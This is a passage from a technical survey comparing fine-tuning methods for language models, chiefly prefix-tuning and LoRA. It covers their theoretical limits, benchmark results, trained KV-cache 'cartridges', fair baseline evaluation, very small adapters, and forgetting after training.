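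| Tables on many subjects | GPT-2 medium | BLEU | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| News summaries | BART | ROUGE-L | 37.25 | 36.05 |
| Summaries, trained on news and tested on sports | BART | ROUGE-L | 30.26 | 31.51 |

The prefixes for tables had about 0.1% as many parameters as the model. For summaries, a prefix with 2% scored 36.05 and one with 0.1% scored 35.05. Li and Liang suggest that summarising is harder for a prefix because the articles are 17 times as long as the tables and the model has to pick out the main points.

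With 50 to 500 training examples, prefix-tuning beat full fine-tuning by 2.9 BLEU on average, and the gap narrowed as the number of examples grew. After training on 100 examples, the fully fine-tuned model wrote that a coffee shop with average customer ratings had low ones, while the model with a prefix got the rating right.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since both models date from 2019. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that prefixes scored well below LoRA on newer models. On questions about dates with six possible answers, where random guessing would score about 17%, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 21.3% with a prefix and 67.4% with LoRA. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 52.0% with a prefix and 61.4% with LoRA.

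The size of the gap between prefix-tuning and LoRA is uncertain. Each round of training added only one example per answer category, and the only learning rate Wang and colleagues report is 0.00002. Prefixes are sensitive to the learning rate, and a low one would also have limited LoRA's performance. Still, the prefix did worse than LoRA in all six of their comparisons, which fits its decline in use.

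### The fixed ratio between tokens

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, gave a structural reason to expect less from a prefix than from changes to the weights. It follows from the attention formula. Suppose the prefix has a single position, with key $k_0$ and value $v_0$. The share of attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$ becomes

$$a'_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\exp(q_i\cdot k_0/\sqrt{d})+\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

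The numerator is the same as without a prefix. The denominator has one new term, and it is the same for every $j$. If $p_i$ is the share that token $i$ now gives to the prefix, all its other shares shrink by the same factor:

$$a'_{ij}=(1-p_i)\,a_{ij},\qquad o'_i=(1-p_i)\,o_i+p_i\,v_0$$

The layer's new output is a weighted mix of its old output and the prefix's value.

Suppose that in "Marie lost her keys", the token "her" gives 0.7 of its attention to "Marie" and 0.3 to "lost". If a prefix takes half of the attention, the shares become 0.35 and 0.15, and if it takes nine tenths, they become 0.07 and 0.03. The ratio is 7 to 3 in both cases, so no prefix can make "lost" get more attention than "Marie" in this layer. A LoRA on the query or key matrix could, because it changes the scores from which the shares are computed.

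In the second equation, a prefix with one position always moves the output towards the same value, $v_0$, and the user's text determines only how far. A longer prefix has several values, which each token could in principle mix differently. But when Petrov and colleagues looked at trained prefixes, the mix stayed nearly constant across inputs. They suspect that attracting attention conflicts with changing the output, because in their setup one trained vector passes through the frozen key and value matrices and has to supply both the key and the value. Li and Liang's method trains keys and values separately, which should remove the conflict, though the ratio of attention between text tokens stays fixed.

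Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on a one-layer transformer that they had trained to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. After full fine-tuning, the model sorted in descending order with 85% accuracy. With a one-position prefix instead, it scored 0%. The original model attends to the smallest digits first, but the new task requires attending to the largest first. A prefix cannot produce that reversal in a single layer.

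### What can change in deeper layers

The ratios between the text tokens' attention weights are certain to stay fixed only in the first attention layer, where the prefix can't change the text's queries and keys. The prefix does change that layer's output, from which the second layer computes its queries and keys. The second layer's attention pattern can therefore shift, even though its own prefix still reduces the attention to every text token by the same proportion.

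Petrov and colleagues worked this out for two attention layers with nothing in between. Let $M$ stand for the second layer's query and key matrices multiplied together. Leaving out a constant factor, the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ in the second layer is

$$s'_{ij}=(1-p_i)(1-p_j)\,o_i^{\top}Mo_j+p_i(1-p_j)\,v_0^{\top}Mo_j+(1-p_i)p_j\,o_i^{\top}Mv_0+p_ip_j\,v_0^{\top}Mv_0$$

The first term is the old score, scaled down. The term with $v_0^{\top}Mo_j$ depends on the content of token $j$, so a prefix could make every token that comes after a name attend to it more. The next term likewise depends on the content of token $i$, and the last involves only the prefix's value. The prefix therefore scales down the existing rule for matching one particular token with another, such as a pronoun with the name it refers to, but doesn't add a new one. Adding one would require changing $M$, which full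 fine-tuning or a LoRA on the query and key matrices can do.

A real model has dozens of layers, with feed-forward parts between the attention layers, so small shifts can build up in ways this calculation doesn't capture. Petrov and colleagues also tested models with several layers, again trained on simple sorting and adding. The new task was to replace each number in a list with how often it occurs, so that 3, 5, 3 becomes 2, 1, 2. A prefix of 12 positions scored 0%, while a rank-1 LoRA with the same number of parameters scored 92%.

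This LoRA adapted only the MLP matrices and left the attention matrices frozen, so the ratios in the first layer were just as fixed as with a prefix. The fixed ratios therefore can't be the whole reason the prefix failed. A likelier reason is the limit on the prefix's output. A prefix pulls all the tokens' vectors towards the same few values, whereas an adapted MLP can change each vector in a way that depends on its contents.

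Wang and colleagues also doubt that fixed attention explains the weakness of prefixes in large models. They removed the prefix positions from the last layer's attention in models with trained prefixes, rescaled the remaining shares to add up to one, and found patterns clearly different from the base model's. They also compared internal vectors halfway through Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a scale where 1 means no difference from the base model. LoRA scored 0.998, while prefixes scored 0.88 with 16 positions, 0.82 with 32 and 0.80 with 64. So the prefixes changed the model's internal vectors far more than LoRA did, but still performed worse.

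One proposed explanation for prefix-tuning's weaknesses is that the prefix and the user's text compete for the same attention. If all positions get equal scores, ten prefix positions take half of the attention when the text has ten tokens, but only 1% when it has 990. Training can raise the prefix's scores to compensate, but a prefix strong enough for a long document may take too much attention away from a short question. Tests of a prefix should therefore cover the range of input lengths that users will send.

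The measurements are consistent with the derivation, which allows attention to shift after the first layer. They are evidence against the simpler claim that prefixes fail in large models because they cannot shift attention at all. But the measurements cover only one example from each of two datasets, and a change in the attention pattern isn't necessarily useful.

The evidence for the trade-off is indirect too. Wang and colleagues' own method, PrefixMemory-Tuning, replaces the competition for attention with a simple addition:

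$$o'_i=o_i+\phi(q_i)^{\top}C$$

Here $C$ is a trained matrix and $\phi$ is a fixed function of the query, so the size of the addition doesn't depend on the length of the text. In Wang and colleagues' six few-shot comparisons, the method beat ordinary prefixes by an average of 29.4 percentage points and LoRA by 8.1. The gain could come from either of the method's two changes, since it stops the prefix from competing with the text for attention and also replaces a handful of values with a more flexible matrix. The lead over LoRA needs checking at higher learning rates, and Wang and colleagues call the method a proof of concept.

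### What the universality proofs cover

Several mathematical results seem to suggest otherwise, because they prove that trained vectors placed before the input can make a transformer compute almost anything.

Petrov and colleagues proved one such result in the same 2023 paper. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^V$ ways to assign an output token to every input token. Putting one text token in front of the input can select at most $V$ of them. They constructed a transformer in which one trained vector can select any of the $V^V$, because the vector contains the full table of assignments and the model only looks up the entry for its input.

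Later proofs cover continuous functions. Petrov and co-authors published one in 2024 for a model with a single attention head. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) summarises it along with related work. These theorems are about *universal approximation*, meaning that for any function in a broad class, some prompt makes the model approximate it as closely as one likes.

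Such a proof typically shows only that some transformer exists for which suitable prompts can produce every function in the class. Someone with a particular trained model needs to know what prompts can do with its fixed weights. Hsu and Lai point out that nothing guarantees training will find weights like those in the proofs, or even come close. The constructions can also be impractical. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that one of them would need a prompt of more than $10^{10^{640}}$ numbers to memorise two short input-output pairs.

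Hsu and Lai removed the need for specially chosen weights. They showed that, with probability one, a one-layer transformer with random, untrained weights has suitable prompts for every function in a broad class. Their construction imitates a standard statistical method that predicts the value at a new point by averaging the known values at other points, weighting nearer points more heavily. Attention suits this method because it already computes weighted averages. Each prompt vector represents one known point, and solving linear equations gives vectors whose attention scores reflect distance. An added constant raises all the prompt's scores, so that the input hardly attends to itself.

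This is consistent with the fixed ratio. The input in the construction is a single token, so there is no pair of text tokens to compare, and nearly all the attention goes to the prompt.

The proof also doesn't show what a trained language model can learn. Its model has one attention layer, no MLP, and random weights, unlike those of a trained model. Hsu and Lai calculate the prompt from the equations, and gradient training on examples may never find it. The prompt can also become very long. For smooth functions of an input that varies in $D$ independent ways, the error bound falls roughly as $n^{-2/(D+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of prompt vectors. With $D=10$, halving the bound takes 64 times as many vectors.

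### How much a prompt can store

Meyer and colleagues ask what prompts can do with any given transformer, which is closer to a trainer's situation. They take a list of inputs, each with a desired output, and ask how many of these pairs a prompt can make the model reproduce to a given precision.

Their proof is a counting argument. If the prompt vectors have limited magnitude, a small change to the prompt can change the outputs only slightly, so only a finite number of prompts have noticeably different effects. That number grows exponentially with the prompt's length, while the number of possible lists of outputs grows exponentially with the number of pairs. Once there are too many pairs for the prompt's length, no prompt can produce most of the lists. For outputs of a given length, the number of pairs a prompt can reliably store therefore grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length.

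The proof is for vectors at the input layer. A similar argument should apply to a prefix, with a larger constant, because a prefix also has a limited number of vectors. LoRA's capacity is also roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so capacity that grows in proportion to size is not a weakness specific to prefixes.

A second theorem limits memorisation however long the prompt is. The limit is at least roughly $(2Lr)^d$, where $L$ measures how strongly the model's output changes with its input, $r$ is the greatest length of a vector, and $d$ is the number of entries in it. Even if $2Lr$ were only 2, a model with 768 entries per vector, such as the older BERT, would have a limit above $10^{231}$ pairs. Real models have trouble with long texts far below that limit, so the theorem doesn't explain why language models get worse with long contexts, although Meyer and colleagues present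 it as a formal explanation.

### The coin-flip experiments

A simple experiment shows more clearly where prompts fall short of LoRA. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to predict coin flips. Each training sequence came from a new coin, whose probability of heads was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the best estimate of the probability that the next flip is heads is $(h+1)/(n+2)$, and the model learned to come close to it.

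They then adapted the model to a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Six trained vectors at the input were enough for optimal predictions, but none of the 64 possible sequences of six real flips was enough. Trained vectors can therefore convey more than text of the same length.

The next target was a mixture of two coins, one with a 20% chance of heads and the other with an 80% chance. Each sequence came from one of the coins, and the input didn't identify which. After six heads and four tails, the 80% coin is 16 times as likely as the other, so the ideal prediction is a 76% chance of heads. The original model's rule gives 58%. No prompt reached the ideal predictions, even with 25 vectors, but full fine-tuning and a rank-4 LoRA on the attention matrices both did.

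Genewein and colleagues explain the difference with probability theory. A text prompt acts like extra flips seen in advance. If the model starts with the belief that all coins are equally likely, any set of flips leads to a belief with a single peak, such as "somewhere around 50%". The mixture requires a belief with two peaks and almost nothing in between. Trained vectors aren't real flips, so the theory doesn't strictly cover them, but the experiment found the same limit for them. Changing the weights can replace the model's rule for updating its beliefs.

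The vectors were only at the input, so this was prompt tuning. The model had a single layer, so a full prefix would have had no deeper layers to act on and would probably have done only a little better. We don't know whether large language models show the same limit on realistic tasks, because their training covers so many kinds of text that it's hard to tell which tasks are new to them.

Pretraining may also be part of the obstacle. When Genewein and colleagues trained a prompt for a transformer with random weights, the model's predictions for the two-coin mixture came close to the optimum, but they quickly got worse on sequences longer than the 50 flips used in training. This result is a small practical counterpart to Hsu and Lai's theorem.

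### Trained caches for long documents

Prefixes are now also used to store long documents. When a model processes a document, it keeps the keys and values of all the tokens in memory, in a *KV cache*. The cache grows with the text and limits how many users a chip can serve. On one high-end chip, the peak throughput of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model falls by a factor of 77 when the context grows from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens.

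Eyuboglu and colleagues replace a document's cache with a much smaller trained one, which they call a cartridge and which is essentially a prefix. They freeze the model, train its keys and values once for each document, and load them whenever someone asks about that document.

The obvious way to train a cartridge is to have the model predict the document's text. That produced cartridges that memorised the document perfectly in 107 times less memory than the ordinary cache. But the model then answered other kinds of questions badly. A better method, called self-study, has two steps:

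1. The model quizzes itself about pieces of the document, which produces a large set of artificial conversations.
2. Training adjusts the cartridge until the model's next-token probabilities match those of the same model with that piece of the document in its context.

On documents of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, these cartridges worked as well as having the text in context and used 38.6 times less memory on average. They also let a model use a text longer than its context window. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained one on a 484,000-token textbook of Kalamang, a language with very little written text, for a Llama model that accepts about 128,000 tokens. With the cartridge, the model translated better than it did with the first 130,000 tokens of the book in context. Two cartridges trained separately also worked together when one was placed after the other.

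A cartridge in prefix form also beat one in LoRA form, both on questions about the document and on unrelated tasks. This reverses the usual ranking, probably because a cartridge is meant to imitate a model that has the text in its context. An ordinary KV cache already does that using only keys and values, so training only has to find a shorter version. The model can already look things up in a text, so it doesn't need a new way of matching tokens.

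*Learned Structure in Cartridges* (2025), an early look at how these caches work, describes the trained keys as routers that different cartridges can share. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) extends the training to large document collections and gives the usual compression as 10 to 100 times.

A firm that trains a cartridge for every contract or patient record could end up with thousands of adapters. The baseline for each is the same frozen model with the original document in its context. A tester can ask both versions the same questions, including some unrelated to the document. If the document doesn't fit in the context, the tester has to give the baseline excerpts instead.

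## Measuring the gain on the trained task

An adapter's gain is the adapted model's score minus the base model's score on the same test. The people who report gains have usually trained the adapter themselves, and they tend to work harder on the adapted model's score than on the base model's. Underestimating the base model's score inflates the gain just as much as overestimating the adapted model's score by the same amount.

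### What a fair comparison needs

The base model should get the best prompt the tester can find, because anyone without the adapter could use that prompt too. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models. Most of the papers reported much lower scores for the untrained models than official or standard evaluations did. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the correctly tested base model. A version of the analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, lists ordinary fixes: the right answer format, better software for extracting answers from the model's text, the recommended sampling settings, and a few worked examples in the prompt.

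The test should contain only examples that played no part in training or in the choice of settings. Trainers therefore hold out a *validation* set for choosing settings and a separate test set for the final score. Using one set for both inflates the result. If a trainer tries twelve equally good learning rates, and chance gives each score a standard deviation of about one point, the best score will be about 1.6 points too high on average.

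Each method also needs its own search for a learning rate, because almost any other method could beat a LoRA trained at the wrong rate. When Lee and colleagues trained a rank-8 LoRA for mathematics on Qwen3-0.6B, at a batch size of 16, it scored 38.9% at the lowest rate they tried, 49.1% at the best and 5.0% at the highest.

Finally, the trainer should repeat the training with several *seeds*, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of $A$. At the second-highest rate in the same search, the LoRA averaged 26.6% with a spread of 22 points between runs, so some runs must have gone well and others failed. Even at sensible settings, a single run can be misleading, as Kazakov and Javat's comparison of DoRA with full fine-tuning showed.

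Comparing runs in pairs removes some of the luck. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning for recognising unsafe prompts. Two runs with the same seed see the examples in the same order, and every run answers the same test questions. If $D_k$ is the difference between the two methods' scores under seed $k$, the average difference over $n$ seeds and its standard error are

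$$\bar D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}D_k,\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac{s_D}{\sqrt n}$$

where $s_D$ is the standard deviation of the differences. With many seeds, an average more than about twice its standard error is unlikely to be luck. With three seeds, it has to be more than four times as large.

Few papers document all this. Li and colleagues reviewed 64 papers that each introduced a method in Hugging Face's adapter library and compared it with other trained methods. (Lee and colleagues' survey also covered 64 papers, but selected them differently.) Nearly all used the same base model and data for both methods in at least one main comparison. Only 25 documented that all the relevant conditions were comparable, including which matrices the adapters covered and how many parameters they had. Nine documented training both methods repeatedly and reported the uncertainty between runs. Seven documented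 choosing each method's learning rate from at least three candidates, using separate validation data.

Most of the other papers were unclear on these points, so the review doesn't show that their comparisons were wrong. But a reader usually can't rule out that a new method's lead of a point or two came from tuning or chance.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning

In Hu and colleagues' first results, LoRA scored slightly higher than full fine-tuning on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. RoBERTa-base, a small model from 2019, averaged 87.2 with LoRA and 86.4 with full fine-tuning. GLUE consists of short classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, so these scores are a poor guide to how LoRA does on long answers or hard reasoning.

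Thinking Machines made a more demanding comparison in 2025, training Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate in every condition. The supervised training used two datasets, one for following instructions and one of worked reasoning. High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had nearly the same learning curves on both. With a 1-billion-parameter model, LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other, which may just be random variation.

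Once the data exceeded a low-rank adapter's capacity, the adapter kept improving but learned more slowly than full fine-tuning. The disadvantage is clearest for datasets on the scale of pretraining, where *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman and colleagues, 2024) also found that LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning.

These supervised results are for loss, which Thinking Machines chose because it gives cleaner curves than scoring sampled answers. Equal loss makes equal task scores likely but doesn't guarantee them, because two models can predict the reference answers equally well and still differ in how often they get a whole problem right.

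For reinforcement learning, the company did score answers. It ran the first tests on the Llama-3.1-8B base model rather than a Qwen model because Qwen's developers had pretrained on data that improves mathematical ability, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning taught. On GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems, LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning even at rank 1, and it worked well at a wider range of learning rates.

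A larger run used Qwen3-8B and a bigger, harder set of problems. The adapters and the fully fine-tuned model scored about the same on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a math competition for strong school students whose problems were not in the training data. Both methods also led the model to write longer solutions, in which it checked its work and backtracked from mistakes.

Reinforcement learning is noisy, so small differences could have gone unnoticed. All the tasks were mathematics problems with answers that software can check. Thinking Machines expects the match to hold at a larger scale. It predicts that a low-rank LoRA could reproduce the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, because the 5.3 million scored answers used in that training provide at most about 5.3 million bits.

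The rank-1 adapter that gained nothing in Yin and colleagues' tests is weaker evidence, because they did not tune its learning rate.

LoRA also does well on narrow programming tasks. Akli and colleagues trained four code models of about 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters to find code from a description, detect vulnerabilities, recognise duplicated code and predict which software tests fail inconsistently. A single adapter trained on all four tasks at once often matched full fine-tuning and sometimes beat it. LoRA was especially good at code search, though inserted adapter layers were the most reliable overall.

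They also prompted much larger general models, with up to 34 billion parameters, on the same tasks, without training them. An adapter-trained model with about 1 billion parameters did better. Most adapter papers leave out this comparison, which matters more to a firm deciding whether to train anything. However, the prompts contained no worked examples and current models are much stronger, so the firm would have to repeat the test.

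### Very small adapters

Morris and colleagues trained the smallest adapters known to help. Besides their 13-parameter result, they report that training a single parameter raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K by about 4 percentage points, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised training of 120 parameters reached only 84%.

On six mathematics tests, most of them harder, the model averaged 40.3% before this training. Reinforcement learning raised the average to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters and 53.2% with 196, while full fine-tuning reached 55.2%. Training 196 parameters gave 87% of the gain from training all 7.6 billion. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best score.

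The gain may be smaller when compared with a well-tested base model. The well-known improvement on GSM8K is from 76% to 91%. But in the comparison on six tests, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% with 13 trained parameters, a gain of less than 4 points instead of 15.

Comparisons with the higher baseline are also uncertain because Morris and colleagues took the scores for the untrained and fully fine-tuned models from another group's paper. Some of the differences may come from how the two groups ran the tests. The AIME part has only 30 problems, so one problem changes its score by 3.3 points.

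Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, tested trained and untrained models with the same software. They made 2,098 training runs on ten models, with eight seeds for most of the smallest adapters. They generated answers both by *sampling*, where the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and by *greedy decoding*, where it always takes the most probable token. The scores below were measured after reinforcement learning of Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with no chatbot training. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH.

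| Trained numbers | GSM8K, sampled | GSM8K, greedy | MATH-500, sampled | MATH-500, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 88.0% | 43.5% | 64.0% |
| 1 | 69.2% | 87.6% | 48.3% | 65.0% |
| 4 | 71.8% | 86.7% | 50.4% | 64.8% |
| 16 | 77.6% | 88.5% | 57.8% | 67.7% |
| 64 | 80.7% | 89.0% | 57.9% | 68.0% |

Training 64 parameters raises the GSM8K score by almost 16 points with sampling, but by only 1 point with greedy decoding. The untrained model with greedy decoding also beats all the sampled adapter results in the table. Anyone using this model for school mathematics would therefore gain more by switching from sampling to greedy decoding than by training the adapter. However, an ordinary LoRA with 81 million parameters scored 72.0% on MATH-500 with sampling, higher than the untrained model's 64.0% with greedy decoding.

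Greedy scores can improve more when training optimises them directly. Reinforcement learning needs varied answers to compare, so it trains for sampled accuracy. But with so few numbers to set, training doesn't need gradients. Kulkarni and colleagues used *Bayesian optimisation*, which tries values for the numbers, scores each attempt on a batch of problems, and fits a statistical model to the scores to choose the next values. When they optimised four numbers for greedy accuracy, the greedy score on MATH-500 rose by 2.4 points, compared with 0.8 for reinforcement learning.

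The gains also depend heavily on the base model. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra training on mathematical text, training eight numbers with reinforcement learning raised the greedy GSM8K score from 68.8% to 79.4%. On the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, training up to four numbers the same way changed accuracy by at most 1.9 points. The training problems may have been too hard for these three models. Before training, they solved only 1 to 5% of MATH-500 with sampling, so they would rarely have received a reward. Morris and colleagues did bring a Llama model to 85% on GSM8K by training 500 numbers, but training fewer than five barely helped.

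The two papers report different gains for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model used in the famous result. Morris and colleagues report a gain of 10 points on MATH-500 with 13 trained parameters, while Kulkarni and colleagues found only 2.9 points even with an ordinary LoRA. Kulkarni and colleagues allowed answers of up to 1,024 tokens, Morris and colleagues allowed about 3,000 in training, and the baselines came from different test set-ups. Very small adapters can raise scores, but the size of the gain depends at least as much on the base model and how testers run it as on the adapter.

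### Prefix-tuning against LoRA

Direct comparisons of prefix-tuning with LoRA have had opposite results, and most use models from 2023 and 2024. In Wang and colleagues' tests, LoRA did better at sorting comments by emotion and short descriptions by topic, as well as on the questions about dates. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, LoRA scored 26.8% for emotions and 89.5% for topics, while a prefix scored 21.2% and 82.0%. The gaps were much wider on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where LoRA scored 36.2% for emotions and 90.1% for topics, while a prefix scored 5.6% and 61.3%.

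Snegha A, Sen and colleagues (2025) found the reverse in *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation*, with a prefix scoring higher than LoRA. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on tens of thousands of English examples and tested it in English and other languages. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the base model averaged 49.9% across 15 languages, LoRA 74.4% and the prefix 78.7%. When the task was to find answers in a passage, LoRA averaged 74.1 and the prefix 78.1 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer.

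The prefix also led by about 4 points in English itself on both tasks, so better transfer between languages can't fully explain its lead. On multiple-choice questions about a text, it led by 7 points in Russian (88.1% to 81.0%) and 11 in Kyrgyz (64.2% to 52.9%). Results for Mistral-7B were similar.

The learning rates could explain much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues' reported rate of 0.00002 is very low for a prefix. Snegha A and colleagues tried rates between 0.0003 and 0.003 and settled on 0.003. Lee and colleagues' LoRA on Qwen3-0.6B had already become unstable at close to that rate.

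Other signs suggest that LoRA was at a disadvantage in the multilingual tests. Snegha A and colleagues set its rank to 4 to give it about as many parameters as the prefix, which had 1.23 million. A rank-4 LoRA on every matrix of this model would have more than 10 million, so theirs probably covered only attention matrices, the placement that learned worse in Thinking Machines' tests.

In one comparison, training a LoRA on English word problems from GSM8K lowered the model's accuracy on English problems from 50.4% to 36.8%. With the same training data, a variant of prefix-tuning that adds a trained control on how strongly the prefix acts raised accuracy to 53.6%. A poorly configured LoRA is a likely cause of the drop, since the data alone did not cause it.

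The amount of data doesn't obviously explain the reversal. Li and Liang's prefixes had done best with little data, but the multilingual tests used up to 100,000 examples, far more than Wang and colleagues used.

The evidence for prefixes over LoRA is stronger when the aim is to store a document. With the Kalamang textbook, translations from Eyuboglu and colleagues' cartridge scored 4.5 ChRF points higher than those from a LoRA of the same size (about 0.6 gigabytes). ChRF scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short letter sequences it shares with a reference translation.

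LoRA remains the better first choice for most tasks, mainly because more people have tested it under good conditions. The claim that prefixes are generally much weaker on recent models rests on a few comparisons with doubtful settings. Someone with a reason to prefer a prefix should train both a prefix and LoRA, tuning the learning rate separately for each.

### Typical effects by situation

The table summarises the effect on the trained task. "No good evidence" means a method might work, but a trainer would have to test it.

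| Purpose of the training | LoRA | Prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Format or style | Matches full fine-tuning on instruction-following data, measured by loss. A good text prompt may be enough. | Matched full fine-tuning on GPT-2 when writing sentences from tables. No good evidence on recent models. |
| Narrow skill | Often matches full fine-tuning with a tuned learning rate. | Mixed: 6 to 46 points behind LoRA in Wang and colleagues' tests, about 4 points ahead in those of Snegha A and colleagues. |
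| New facts | Can store them up to its capacity. Little good evidence on how well the model then uses them. | Works well for the contents of a given document, and beat LoRA there. |
| Large new domain | Learns more slowly than full fine-tuning once the data exceed its capacity. | No good evidence. |
| Reinforcement learning | Matches full fine-tuning on mathematics, even at rank 1. No good evidence on tasks without checkable answers. | No good evidence. |

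## Checking for lost abilities and changed safety behaviour

An adapter that raises a model's score on the task it was trained for can make the model worse at other things. Researchers call this *forgetting*, although the frozen weights are unchanged and removing an unmerged adapter restores the base model. Most people only use the model with the adapter attached, so that is the version to test. An adapter can also change propensities, such as how readily the model refuses dangerous requests, which tests of ability won't reveal.

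### How much LoRA forgets

The best-known experiment on forgetting, reported in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), used Llama-2-7B, which is now an old model. For both programming and mathematics, Biderman, Portes and colleagues trained it on questions and answers (73 million tokens for programming, 103 million for mathematics) and, separately, on up to 20 billion tokens of ordinary text or code. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256 on every matrix, and tuned the learning rate for each method. They measured forgetting by the average score on three tests unrelated to the training: picking the most likely continuation of a described event, working out what a pronoun refers to, and answering school science questions.

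LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning. After training on 20 billion tokens of Python code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The best LoRA model solved 22.4%, about what full fine-tuning had reached after 4 billion tokens. When the training data was programming questions and answers, the gap depended on LoRA's rank. After four passes through that data, rank 16 reached 35.8% and rank 64 reached 41.7%, while rank 256 matched full fine-tuning at just under 50%.

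LoRA also forgot less than full fine-tuning. After training on the Python code, the average on the three unrelated tests was 61.7% with a rank-256 LoRA and 54.5% with full fine-tuning. After training on the programming questions, it was 50.9% with a rank-64 LoRA and 41.4% with full fine-tuning. The difference was much smaller in mathematics, where the rank-256 LoRA scored 56.7% and full fine-tuning 55.9% after 16 passes through the questions.

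On programming questions, LoRA at rank 256 solved as many problems as full fine-tuning and still forgot less. This is evidence that LoRA's better retention is not simply a result of weaker learning. Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways of restraining full fine-tuning, did not achieve the same balance of learning and retention. In mathematics, however, full fine-tuning had a slightly better balance than LoRA. LoRA's advantage therefore depends on the subject and on the rank, since higher ranks generally learn more but also forget more.

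A model fine-tuned with plain LoRA can still forget a lot. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports a substantial drop in performance on earlier material as the model improves on the new task. Penalizing changes to the weights that matter most for the earlier material recovered roughly 4 percentage points. A heavier penalty reduced forgetting further but slowed learning.

### New directions in the weights

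Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for the cause of forgetting in the weights themselves. They used the same decomposition as PiSSA, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each piece adds the direction $u_i$ to the output in proportion to how far the input points in the direction $v_i$, and $\sigma_i$ sets the strength.

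Each of the strongest pieces of the weight matrix still closely resembled a piece of the original matrix after full fine-tuning, while some of the strongest pieces after LoRA training pointed in directions unlike any of the original ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these *intruder dimensions*, and found them in Llama-2-7B at ranks up to 256 but not in a rank-2,048 LoRA trained on mathematics.

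One experiment tested whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting by weakening the strongest one in each matrix and leaving everything else unchanged. In a rank-256 LoRA trained on mathematics, reducing these dimensions to 30% of their strength undid a third of the forgetting, measured by the loss on pretraining text, and lowered task accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening pieces from the original model of similar strength instead made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that intruder dimensions cause forgetting and that performance on the trained task barely depends on keeping them at full strength.

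In the same experiments, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning in most comparisons, even when both methods reached the same task accuracy. But on RoBERTa-base, a LoRA model trained with a high learning rate had many intruder dimensions and forgot more than full fine-tuning. Keeping $\alpha$ at 8 instead of setting it to twice the rank also led to more forgetting at about the same task score.

Shuttleworth and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-base on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA adapter into the weights before starting the next task. The LoRA versions lost earlier skills faster than the fully fine-tuned model, and the lowest-rank versions lost them fastest, because each task added its own intruder dimensions. Someone with several adapters should therefore keep them separate where possible, and someone who receives a merged model should ask how many adapters went into it.

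Counting intruder dimensions requires no test data, so Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest using it to choose between two models with equal task scores. This seems reasonable, but the count doesn't show which abilities have declined.

### Similar scores, different losses

A more recent experiment by Li and colleagues compares six methods on newer models. Four are LoRA, DoRA, PiSSA and MiLoRA. The fifth, orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT), multiplies each weight matrix by a trained rotation instead of adding something to it. The sixth, HRA, multiplies it by a series of trained reflections. Li and colleagues gave each method 20,000 examples and roughly the same number of trained parameters, tried five learning rates, and trained with three seeds.

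The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B after training on Python code. Forgetting here is the rise in loss on 200 Wikipedia articles. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are sets of programming problems with stricter checks than the original HumanEval and MBPP.

| Method | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Rise in general-text loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.7% | 50.8% | 0 |
| LoRA | 37.0% | 54.8% | 0.011 |
| DoRA | 37.8% | 56.1% | 0.014 |
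| HRA | 35.6% | 55.6% | 0.015 |
| MiLoRA | 37.8% | 54.1% | 0.023 |
| OFT | 39.0% | 54.4% | 0.025 |
| PiSSA | 40.5% | 53.9% | 0.043 |

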